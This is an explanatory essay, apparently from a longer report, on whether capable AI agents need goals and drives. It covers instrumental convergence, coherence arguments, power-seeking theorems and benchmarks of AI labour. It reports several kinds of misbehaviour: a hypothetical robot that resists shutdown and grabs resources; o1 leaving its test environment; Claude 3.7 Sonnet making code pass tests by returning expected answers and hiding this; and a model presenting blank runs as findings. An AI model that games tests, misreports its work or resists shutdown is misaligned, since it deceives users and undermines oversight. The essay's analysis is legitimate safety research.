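Gwern argues that agents will also be more *intelligent* than tools. A system that only answers questions is limited to the data it is given, while an agent can decide what to examine, how long to think about it, what to try and which examples to learn from.

Suppose the firm wants to find the pressure at which a new seal starts to leak, somewhere between 0 and 10 bar, to the nearest hundredth. A fixed plan that tries every value takes 1,000 tests. A system that uses each result to choose the next test can start at 5 bar, move to 2.5 or 7.5, and keep halving the range until it finishes in ten tests. Gwern cites the same pattern in a toy machine learning problem, where the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if they are chosen at random, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if the learner picks them.

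Passive data sometimes contains almost nothing to learn from. A robot arm's random movements rarely end with its hand gripping a cup, so a million recordings may not include one success. A robot that tries its best guess, sees how close it came and adjusts can learn to grip the cup. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise argue that every action is also an experiment, because its outcome can contradict what the agent expected.

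Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can restrict itself to giving answers, so it can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These are good arguments against AI that never acts in the world, but they give little reason to think AI needs drives. Gwern's examples of agency include very small decisions, such as how much weight a network gives each word in a sentence. Today's language models do this constantly, and it doesn't give them ambitions. The seal tester likewise no longer needs pressure readings once it has found the leak. A system that kept collecting knowledge for tasks nobody had given it yet would be more worrying. But a firm that wanted knowledge collected in advance could assign the system two hours of reading about rubber every week and cancel the assignment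 later.

Chai and Railton point out that the people who operate current AI agents mostly set the agents' goals, and that the agents choose only plans and sub-goals. They also say the idea of agency doesn't require this. Animals and people revise their final goals too, and Chai and Railton think that fixed responses make an agent less flexible when circumstances change. But the seal system can adapt without choosing its own ends, because its production director can revise its goals, which nobody does for a wild animal.

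### Planning to plan better

Kokotajlo's own argument for expecting agents to win starts from *P₂B* (a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better"), a post he wrote with Ramana Kumar. They define planning as using a model of the world to predict the results of various actions, and then taking the actions with good results. They observe that most good plans include steps towards making better plans.

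The usual instrumental goals all fit this description. Staying switched on means that a planner with the same goal still exists, money gives it better options, and learning makes its predictions more accurate. A harmless act like looking up from a phone to see where the door is also makes predictions more accurate.

Kokotajlo concludes from this that people working with AI tools will eventually lose to AI agents. He argues that the best way to reach a sufficiently difficult goal is to accumulate knowledge, money and influence, use them to get more, and turn to the goal itself near the end. He compares this strategy to a car, which keeps its passenger in a compartment and otherwise ignores them until they arrive. The rider of a dirt bike helps by shifting their weight, but in a more powerful vehicle on a harder journey the passenger is dead weight. Similarly, a person who approves each step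 of an AI's plan would only hold it back, because AI could do that part faster and better. Better tools wouldn't help the people win, since the AI agents could use them too.

Kokotajlo calls the theory a beta version, based on analogies and intuitions rather than a proof or decisive study. Readers had already objected to the foundations of *P₂B*. One argued that we could just as well say better planning serves the acquisition of resources as the reverse. Another pointed out that an ideal policy could be a giant lookup table, which would have no planning left to improve but would still tend to seek power. Kumar and Kokotajlo concede that their broad definitions make the central claim close to trivial, but they defend it as a useful way of looking at the subject.

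They also consider a planner that keeps improving its plans and never makes a pump. They answer that a planner should take the direct route to its goal whenever one is obvious. That limits how far the argument applies to ordinary work. A planner with eighteen months and a fixed budget would do well to learn some chemistry and hire a laboratory, but a campaign for influence over the rubber industry would probably miss the deadline. Kokotajlo's strategy suits goals that are enormous relative to the resources available, and few jobs have such goals.

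The car analogy also fits poorly with the claim that AI needs ends of its own. A passenger chooses where to go without helping to turn the wheels, and a taxi takes the next passenger somewhere else. Chai and Railton use driverless taxis to argue that a rider couldn't specify every action on the way and doesn't need to. Kokotajlo would accept this, since he describes the AI that carries a person along for the ride as an agent aligned with humans.

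But *P₂B* also argues that a planner has reason to protect its current goal from change. A taxi that did this would refuse to let anyone change the destination. People often cite mathematical results known as coherence theorems when discussing the separate question of whether merely having a goal pushes a system to protect it.

### Originality and move 37

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Hardly any human player would have considered its 37th move in the second game, which turned out to be excellent. Rohin Shah uses the move as an example of why goal-directed behaviour is useful. A system that looks for whatever achieves the goal can find methods its makers never thought of, and Shah knows of few other ways to get AI past human performance.

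AlphaGo's training supports him. As Gwern recounts, the program first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, with winning as the measure of success. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and, according to Chai and Railton, played better as a result.

AlphaGo found move 37 because it judged moves by whether they helped to win, not by whether a person would have played them. That required a target, but the programmers supplied it and it applied to one game at a time, so AlphaGo could play the move without caring about Go once the game was over.

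Business goals are harder to write down than winning at Go, which has an exact definition. A request for "a good pump" leaves out much of what the firm cares about. A system that searches widely for a pump that meets the written specification may find one that passes every test but that no mechanic can repair. The system could cause this serious problem by pursuing an assigned goal, without having any drives of its own.

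Shah thinks it is worth looking for other ways to exceed human performance. Developers could teach a system to reason as people do and then let it reason for much longer than a person could. They could also build one that stays uncertain about what its users want and asks them when the options are very different.

In the debate under his post, Soares proposed a test of originality for language models. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The model would pass if it pointed out how hard it is to list everything worth wanting and proposed ways to specify human values indirectly, as later philosophers and AI researchers did. Soares considered this some evidence of deep and novel thinking. A pass wouldn't show whether the model wanted anything, since it might only be good at philosophy when asked.

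### Copying someone who has goals

Firms might train AI to copy their staff in the hope of avoiding AI with goals, but the copy may need goals too. Shah had suggested imitation as a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. A reader of his post objected that if the person being copied has goals, the imitator can only predict what they would do in a new situation by reasoning in the same way. An imitator that can't handle new situations is closer to a tool.

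The objection is strong for the purchasing manager. A system trained on ten years of her emails has no example of a part's only maker shutting down. To predict her response, it has to work out, as she would, what would keep the pumps in production.

Shah partly agreed. He said that humans aren't entirely goal-directed, so an AI that imitates a human needn't be either. But he also thought that a borrowed goal was different in kind from a goal of the assistant's own. If he switches goals and his assistant switches with him, then the assistant was directed at whatever goal he had, not at the first goal itself, and it wouldn't have all the usual instrumental goals for itself.

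Another reader asked what would make the assistant switch goals, since a network trained on somebody's work will presumably keep pursuing the old goal if its training stops before the person moves on. Shah replied that he had been imagining a system that keeps learning from the person, and he accepted the point for systems that stop learning. Firms mostly use models whose main training has finished, so a copy of the purchasing manager would need to take its new goal from its instructions. If it ignored them and kept buying seals, it would have acquired a drive through imitation.

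An imitator that has seen a person acquire a resource will acquire it in the same way. A well-designed imitator would take an unfamiliar resource only if it was confident that the person would, and would otherwise watch or ask. Shah acknowledged that ordinary imitation learning doesn't include this safeguard. The system would extrapolate somehow, and might take the resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody could have it.

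One participant pointed out that if a purchasing manager became cleverer, she would get better at achieving her own ends, whereas a cleverer imitator should only get better at predicting what the original manager would do. This seems the best reason to think that imitation differs from wanting, though it assumes that training produced an imitator.

### From initiative to being driven

Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary of the relevant chapter in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they argue that people can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires of its own, but don't insist that it does. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's companion website, adds that longer tasks require more initiative, that AI companies are training their systems to do longer tasks, and that as AIs become more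 effective "they tend to get more driven".

Not all the examples on the page support that last step. In one, OpenAI's o1 model found that its test was broken, got out of the test environment and fixed the test. That took initiative, and its developers had reason to be alarmed, but the model was still trying to complete the test. In another, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made faulty code pass tests by having it return the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this from them. Nobody had asked it to do that, and it happened in many people's projects, so it is better evidence of something that persists across tasks. But it appears to be a by-product of rewarding code that passes tests, and such rewards can be given on short tasks as well as long ones.

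Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that using the word "goal" for both animals and software may be an accident of language. He says evolved creatures have drives that stay the same in every context and are tied to self-preservation, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. If nobody asks them anything, he says, they will do nothing indefinitely. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, similarly traces people's intuitions about intelligence to its earlier examples, which all came from biological evolution.

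That is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent machine must resemble an animal. But idleness between questions is weak evidence that a system has no drives. A purchasing manager still has drives while she is asleep and doing nothing for the firm, and a tendency to cheat on tests could stay inactive until the next test. The software around a system can also run it every hour on a timer, without anyone asking it a question.

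### How far up the ladder?

Soares's four steps support the claim that the seal project needs a system on the third rung, one that pursues an assigned goal over obstacles. They make it very hard to believe that a system on the second rung, which follows a mostly known route, could finish the project. His further claim about unintended targets would, if true, put the system on the fourth rung, and his prediction that it will resist shutdown would put it on the fifth. Both depend on what training puts into a system, not on how long its tasks are. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 version of the argument has the same division between the initiative that long tasks require and the drives that training might add.

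Gwern's argument clearly supports more than the first rung, and often supports the third, because a system that chooses its own experiments needs a goal to guide the choice. Move 37 also belongs on the third rung, although Go is so well defined that one could argue for the second. Imitating a goal-directed person in new situations takes third-rung reasoning too, and reaches the fourth rung only if the copy keeps the old goal when its instructions change.

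Kokotajlo's argument is the only one directly about the fifth rung. It succeeds for a system with a vast goal, plenty of time and nobody limiting what it may acquire. For a system with a budget, a deadline and a director who can cancel the project, it supports only the third rung, learning and preparation in the service of an assigned goal.

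## Would having a goal push a system towards consistency and power?

Suppose the pump manufacturer decides that chasing castings and redesigning seals do require a system that pursues an assigned goal despite obstacles. The firm buys one and wants it to have no other drives, but may be unable to prevent them. According to a well-known argument, any capable system with a goal has reasons to become more consistent, stay switched on and gather resources, whatever the goal is.

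### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a robot that plays chess. He claims that without special precautions, even this seemingly harmless robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

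Nobody gave the robot those aims. But it can't win games while it is off, and it plays better with more computing power. Omohundro derives a whole list of drives in this way. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to:

- study their own workings and improve them
- clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score
- act roughly as a rational agent does in economic theory
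- protect the utility function from changes, and protect whatever measures the score from tampering
- protect themselves from damage
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it, which leaves room for designers to prevent one. Most of these drives also depend on the original goal. If the robot stopped caring about chess, it would have no more use for money. A robot that stops anyone from changing its goal therefore keeps the other drives too, and the firm might be unable to withdraw the goal it assigned.

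In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), Peter Salib disputes that AI would have a drive to self-improve. One reason to doubt this drive is that it can conflict with another on Omohundro's list, the drive to protect one's goal. A robot that wants to keep its goal would want to avoid rewriting itself if it might end up with a different one.

Omohundro moves quickly from the claim that something would help the robot to the claim that the robot will seek it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, he says the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and will therefore develop subgoals to acquire more. This assumes that the robot realises money would help, has some way of getting it, expects the effort to help more than further practice would, and has no rule or other value that forbids it.

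Ordinary chess programs don't meet the first condition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves its designers defined, so the program can't pursue that goal by getting money. This is convincing for chess programs but less reassuring about purchasing software with a browser, an email account and access to the company's bank, because that software already reasons about money and people. Whether it would seek power depends on how far ahead its goal extends and what else it values.

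### Paying to go round in a circle

The case for the drives towards a utility function and economic rationality rests on what writers on AI call coherence arguments. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro supposes that the chess robot should also play checkers. It then has to weigh the two games against each other whenever it acts, and it can use a utility function to do so. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a system without consistent weights will do badly by its own standards.

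The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose the firm's software compares foundries two at a time and goes by whichever difference stands out most. Arden beats Bell on price, Bell beats Crewe on delivery, and Crewe beats Arden on quality. The software will pay £50 to switch to a foundry it prefers. A broker who notices this can make three offers:

1. The firm has a contract with Arden. The broker offers Crewe instead, and the software pays £50 to switch.
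2. The broker offers Bell instead of Crewe, and the software pays another £50.
3. The broker offers Arden instead of Bell, and the software pays £50 again.

The firm now has the same contract it started with but £150 less, and the broker can repeat the trades. The software could prevent this by ranking all three foundries on one measure, such as price plus the expected cost of delays and faulty castings.

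A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends the idea to uncertain outcomes. If a system's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences, we can give each outcome a number such that the system always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Suppose that castings on time score 10, late castings score 4 and no castings score 0. A foundry that delivers on time in 80 per cent of cases and not at all in the rest averages 8, so the system prefers it to a foundry that is always late, which averages 4.

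According to the argument for AI risk, a clever system would notice that it was losing money and fix its preferences, and so become a coherent agent with a reason to control nearly everything.

### A score that fits any behaviour

Rohin Shah accepts the theorem but denies that it predicts how a system will behave. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the system could have a utility function that rates that history highest.

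Shah gives a recipe for such a function. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is the next action, then

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The recipe works even for the software in the money pump. At the first offer, the software would in fact switch to Crewe, so switching scores 1. After that, it would switch to Bell and then back to Arden, and each of these switches also scores 1. Its total is 3, the highest possible, even though it loses £150. If it had sensibly refused the second offer, it would have scored 0 for that move and at most 2 overall. The recipe can also give a perfect score to a robot that only twitches on the floor.

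Nobody can write down the function without already knowing what the system will do, so the function can't help predict the system's behaviour. If every possible behaviour maximises some score, learning that a system maximises a score doesn't tell anyone whether it will take over the warehouse.

The foundry trades look irrational only if we assume that the software's preferences are only about which contract the firm ends up with, not how it got there. That assumption isn't always right. As Grace points out, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may simply have wanted a trip, and the airline hasn't exploited them. The assumption is obviously reasonable for purchasing software, but that follows from what the firm wants the software for, not from the theorem.

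Training could also push a system towards consistency. If a developer scores the software by the firm's bank balance at the end of the year, versions that pay to end up back where they started will score badly, and training will tend to remove them. Shah accepts arguments of this sort and thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he objects to the claim that mathematics alone shows that intelligent systems must be goal-directed.

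### Pressure towards consistency

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his logic but argues that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests what that connection might be. First, coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. Second, whether a system is coherent depends on its internal preferences, not only on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behaviour.

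In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays an extra dollar a week for classes they can't attend. If the program wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these preferences differently each time it compares two options, then it is wasting money that it wants the user to keep, and so it has a reason to change. From the outside, though, an observer could say that the program likes that exact sequence of purchases.

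Grace expects such a change to leave the program similar to before but less wasteful. If a system is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. Waste also makes a system less effective at influencing the world, just as a company achieves less if it keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans. So she thinks more consistent systems will usually pursue their goals more forcefully. AI Impacts' *Agency* likewise concludes that anything with preferences probably faces this kind of pressure.

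The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and haven't managed it. The pressure also doesn't obviously apply to systems without anything like preferences, such as the bundles of reflexes she describes.

Attempts at repair can fail too. In her 2022 essay, Grace describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples:

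apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The creature notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides that they are equally good:

apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones. A trader can now charge the creature for two trades on each trip round the circle instead of three, but the creature will still keep paying to get its apple back. Grace guesses that failures like this are rarer than successful repairs, but the example shows that a series of sensible-looking corrections needn't produce a coherent agent.

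A system may also have little reason to fix its circular preferences. The pump manufacturer loses money quickly only if a broker notices the circularity and keeps making offers. If the firm reconsiders its foundry once a year, the same preferences cost it at most £50 a year in switching fees. A full review of the software's preferences could easily cost more than that. The software might also keep its preferences and avoid rapid losses by following a rule against switching foundries twice in a year.

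Grace lists three ways a system could become more consistent: it could reform itself, its makers could reform it, or consistent systems could outcompete inconsistent ones. If the purchasing director finds the £150 loss and has an engineer add a formula for comparing foundries, the software becomes more consistent but gains no tendency to reform itself. Coherence arguments give the firm a good reason to want consistent software, but on their own they don't show that the software will seek consistency.

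### Counting the goals that favour staying on

A perfectly consistent system might still not seek power. In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, asked how *many* possible goals favour keeping options open.

Suppose a patient system cares only about which state it ends up in. It can shut down for good, or stay on and later settle in state B or state C. The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, and B or C has it in the other four. If staying on led to nine possible end states with different values, it would be the better choice in nine-tenths of the assignments.

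The full model, as Thorstad presents it, has a finite number of states, actions that move the system between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count, so that a reward *t* steps away is worth γ<sup>*t*</sup> times its full value. The model assumes that the system always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state *s* as

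Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the system can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power is about the future. The average covers all the reward functions the system might have, weighted by how likely each is. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

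The paper proves two main results. First, if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, once the states are relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Second, if two actions lead to separate regions, and one region's futures include a copy of the other's, then the action leading to the region with the larger set of futures is at least as likely to be optimal under most shufflings. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

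Turner and colleagues also suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal systems will tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Of their claims, this one matters most for the argument about catastrophe, but they conjecture it rather than prove it.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised these results in two papers. In the 2024 paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, he argues that the theorems don't establish what the argument needs. They concern shutdown and keeping options open, and they count any ability to achieve one's goals as power, even if the goal is to save the whales. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume little about a system's designers, very few instrumental goals remain: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that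 disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

His 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead agents to seek the same means, adds a thought experiment. Designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings of the rewards favour going there. Defenders of the shutdown argument could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make AI safe. They could instead reply that a sophisticated system would see all the sheep-counting as much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the system will do, which undermines the shutdown argument too.

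This seems a serious problem. Whether "most" goals favour staying on depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the possible futures, and an AI system needn't value those futures according to the same divisions.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual system by shuffling rewards. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. If we added blackmail and murder as options and shuffled the values he puts on all four outcomes, most arrangements would favour a crime. This wouldn't show that he had come close to being a criminal, because his values didn't come from a random shuffle. An AI system's values don't either. They come from training, which the mathematical model leaves out.

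His remaining objections are to the kind of agent in the models, which is clever enough to overpower humanity but has only a simple reward function and does not appreciate why doing so would be wrong. Yet even existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

### What is left of the case for power-seeking

The best defence of instrumental convergence is based on the gap between what people write down and what they care about, as in the request for "a good pump", rather than on pure mathematics. If training makes a system care only about what its makers wrote down, it will be indifferent to much of what people value.

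In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, as Thorstad describes it, a superintelligent agent moves resources among regions of the universe to get the highest total value. The agent loses nothing by draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. The purchasing department could likewise drain the maintenance budget without being hostile to maintenance.

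This argument requires only that some capable systems care too little about the things their makers forgot to mention, not that most possible goals are dangerous. Thorstad says the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement. Defenders of the argument can agree but reply that it is hard to judge what a trained system values.

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad answers that systems which understand language and morality don't need people to list every forbidden method. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the unstated limits, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had real power and the forbidden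 method worked, because the model only had to answer a question.

So the instrumental convergence thesis seems right that a system has an incentive to seek power if it plans far ahead, tries to get as much of something as possible and gives little weight to anything else. But the theorems don't show that ordinary assigned goals produce such systems.

### Goals that come to an end

Many business goals leave little time for power-seeking to help. Grace observes that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time raising money to invest in better chess-playing. A chess robot becomes dangerous if it instead cares about all the games it might ever play.

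Suppose the purchasing software could take control of the freight budget by spending ten days' worth of effort, and would then save one day's worth each month. If it cares only about castings due in a fortnight, the scheme is a waste of effort. If its goal has no end date and it discounts each month by a factor of γ, the future savings are worth

γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup> + … = γ/(1 − γ) days

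When γ is 0.9, that is nine days, so the scheme still isn't worth ten days. When γ is 0.99, it is 99 days, and taking over the budget looks well worth it. This is also why Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources concerns values of γ close to 1.

A deadline doesn't prevent every bad shortcut, since software with one day left could still use the finance director's password to charter a plane. The firm therefore also has to limit the scope of the goal by specifying which methods the software may use, how much it may spend and how much success is enough. If the firm tells the software to make delivery by the 14th as likely as possible, the software could order the same castings from three foundries. If each foundry independently delivers on time nine times in ten, ordering from all three raises the chance of on-time delivery from 90 to 99.9 per cent but leaves the firm with up to three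 sets of castings. An instruction to place one order, with a £4,000 limit on extra freight, would prevent the duplicate orders.

The purchasing manager's duties differ in how long their goals last. Matching an invoice takes minutes and chasing the castings takes weeks, so neither gives the software much reason to build up influence. Renegotiating a contract requires planning further ahead, to keep the foundry in business, but one or two years would usually be enough. Grace points out that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years, so training AI to have extremely long-term goals may not be very profitable.

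Watching for shortages is the duty most likely to become open-ended. The goal "keep the pump line supplied" has no natural end, and extra stock, money or control over suppliers could always make a stoppage slightly less likely. Besides limiting the software to reports, the firm could assign it the job one quarter at a time. The reports could still cover later shortages, but if the software's only goal were to produce this quarter's reports, it would have no reason to secure its own renewal.

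That depends on the software having the goal the firm wrote down. Grace thinks it unclear whether training on fairly short-term goals naturally produces systems with very long-term ones, though she allows that it might. If training had instead given the software the goal of uninterrupted pump production for its own sake, the quarterly renewal could threaten that goal by interrupting production.

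## What do today's systems lack that workers have, and is it a drive to improve?

The purchasing software in these examples is imaginary, but real AI systems already do some paid work and fail at much more. Automating work may require drives if these systems fail because they don't care whether the job gets done, or because nothing pushes them to get better at it. If they fail for other reasons, giving them drives wouldn't help much.

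### How much paid work can AI do?

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animating an advertisement, drawing floor plans and modelling a ring. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and it passes if human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

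*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) presented the first results, in which the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8 per cent, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six.

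Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center gave the newer models up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional programs.

AI systems look better on OpenAI's GDPval. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. One task, for example, is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment firm. Experts in the same field compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. Gizmodo reported that when OpenAI launched the test in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent.

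Models score much lower on a newer test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12 per cent on tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report by Tamindir, adds that every model scored zero in law, and that an agent working on a finance task has to find the information it needs among thousands of files. GDPval tasks come with that information. Some of the low scores instead reflect safety filters, which held back two of the leading models in fields like biology and cybersecurity.

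Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the AI one fixed brief and grade what it hands in. Nobody answers its questions or changes the brief halfway through. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients, or whose results take a long time to judge. Tests like these could include a task like matching the pump manufacturer's invoices, but not negotiating with the foundry for two months. They also can't measure the kind of initiative the manager showed over the rubber seals, because someone assigns every task.

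### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI systems attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

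*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The system then succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person four hours, but on only about 9 per cent of tasks that take 160 hours, roughly a month's work. A firm that needs a success rate of 80 per cent could rely on it only for tasks of up to four hours.

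METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR's next update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

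The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

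The horizons may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems there can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests, because real work is messier. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. Current models can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

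That result is only weak evidence against Soares's argument that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things. If today's systems failed mainly because they didn't keep at a goal, they should do worst on the longest projects. But Brand and Burnham suggest that many of the projects take people a long time because they involve a lot of fiddly detail, and sixty hours of such work may contain few of the unforeseen obstacles that Soares's argument is about.

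### Why do agents fail?

An AI system may lack the skill for a task, lose track of what it was doing, run in a poor scaffold (the software around the model), fail to learn from experience, or fail to act without being asked. A drive to improve would help with some of these problems more than others.

Many failures on the Remote Labor Index came from a lack of skill. Scale AI found that 45.6 per cent of the failed projects it analysed from 2025 agents were of poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's. Another 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between views. Some projects had more than one problem. The Lowdown Blog (2026) traces many of the failures to poor visual understanding and a lack of long-term memory. Wanting to please the client wouldn't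 help a system notice a crude drawing if it lacks the visual understanding to do so.

Other failures look more like carelessness. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely examine it critically. A human freelancer who took pride in her work might check it several times. The Center got some of the same benefit by adding a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the result or the money runs out. This improved the results without either agent needing to care about the client.

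A stronger urge to check might not be enough. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. The critic can at least open the file. If the purchasing software had misread a delivery date, rereading its own notes probably wouldn't fix the mistake, but calling the foundry would.

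Poor judgement is a harder case. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards that a human's work would have to meet. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these blanks as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

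Plenty of sincere researchers have been misled by faults in their own equipment, and they learned to check for them through training and embarrassment. A strong desire for the truth might still have made a researcher more suspicious of this result. Newsroom America gives a simpler reason why AI judgement lags. Reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but it is hard to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. On this view, the models lack a good source of feedback on their judgement, and giving them a drive wouldn't provide it.

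### Forgetting the goal

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks to find out what goes wrong, either by adding necessary steps to simple tasks or by joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so an agent repeating the same action doesn't make the task longer. The tasks involved websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected over 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude.

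They sorted the failures into seven types:

- not noticing that the surroundings have changed
- misunderstanding the instructions
- making false assumptions
- planning badly
- building on earlier mistakes
- running out of memory
- forgetting a requirement given earlier

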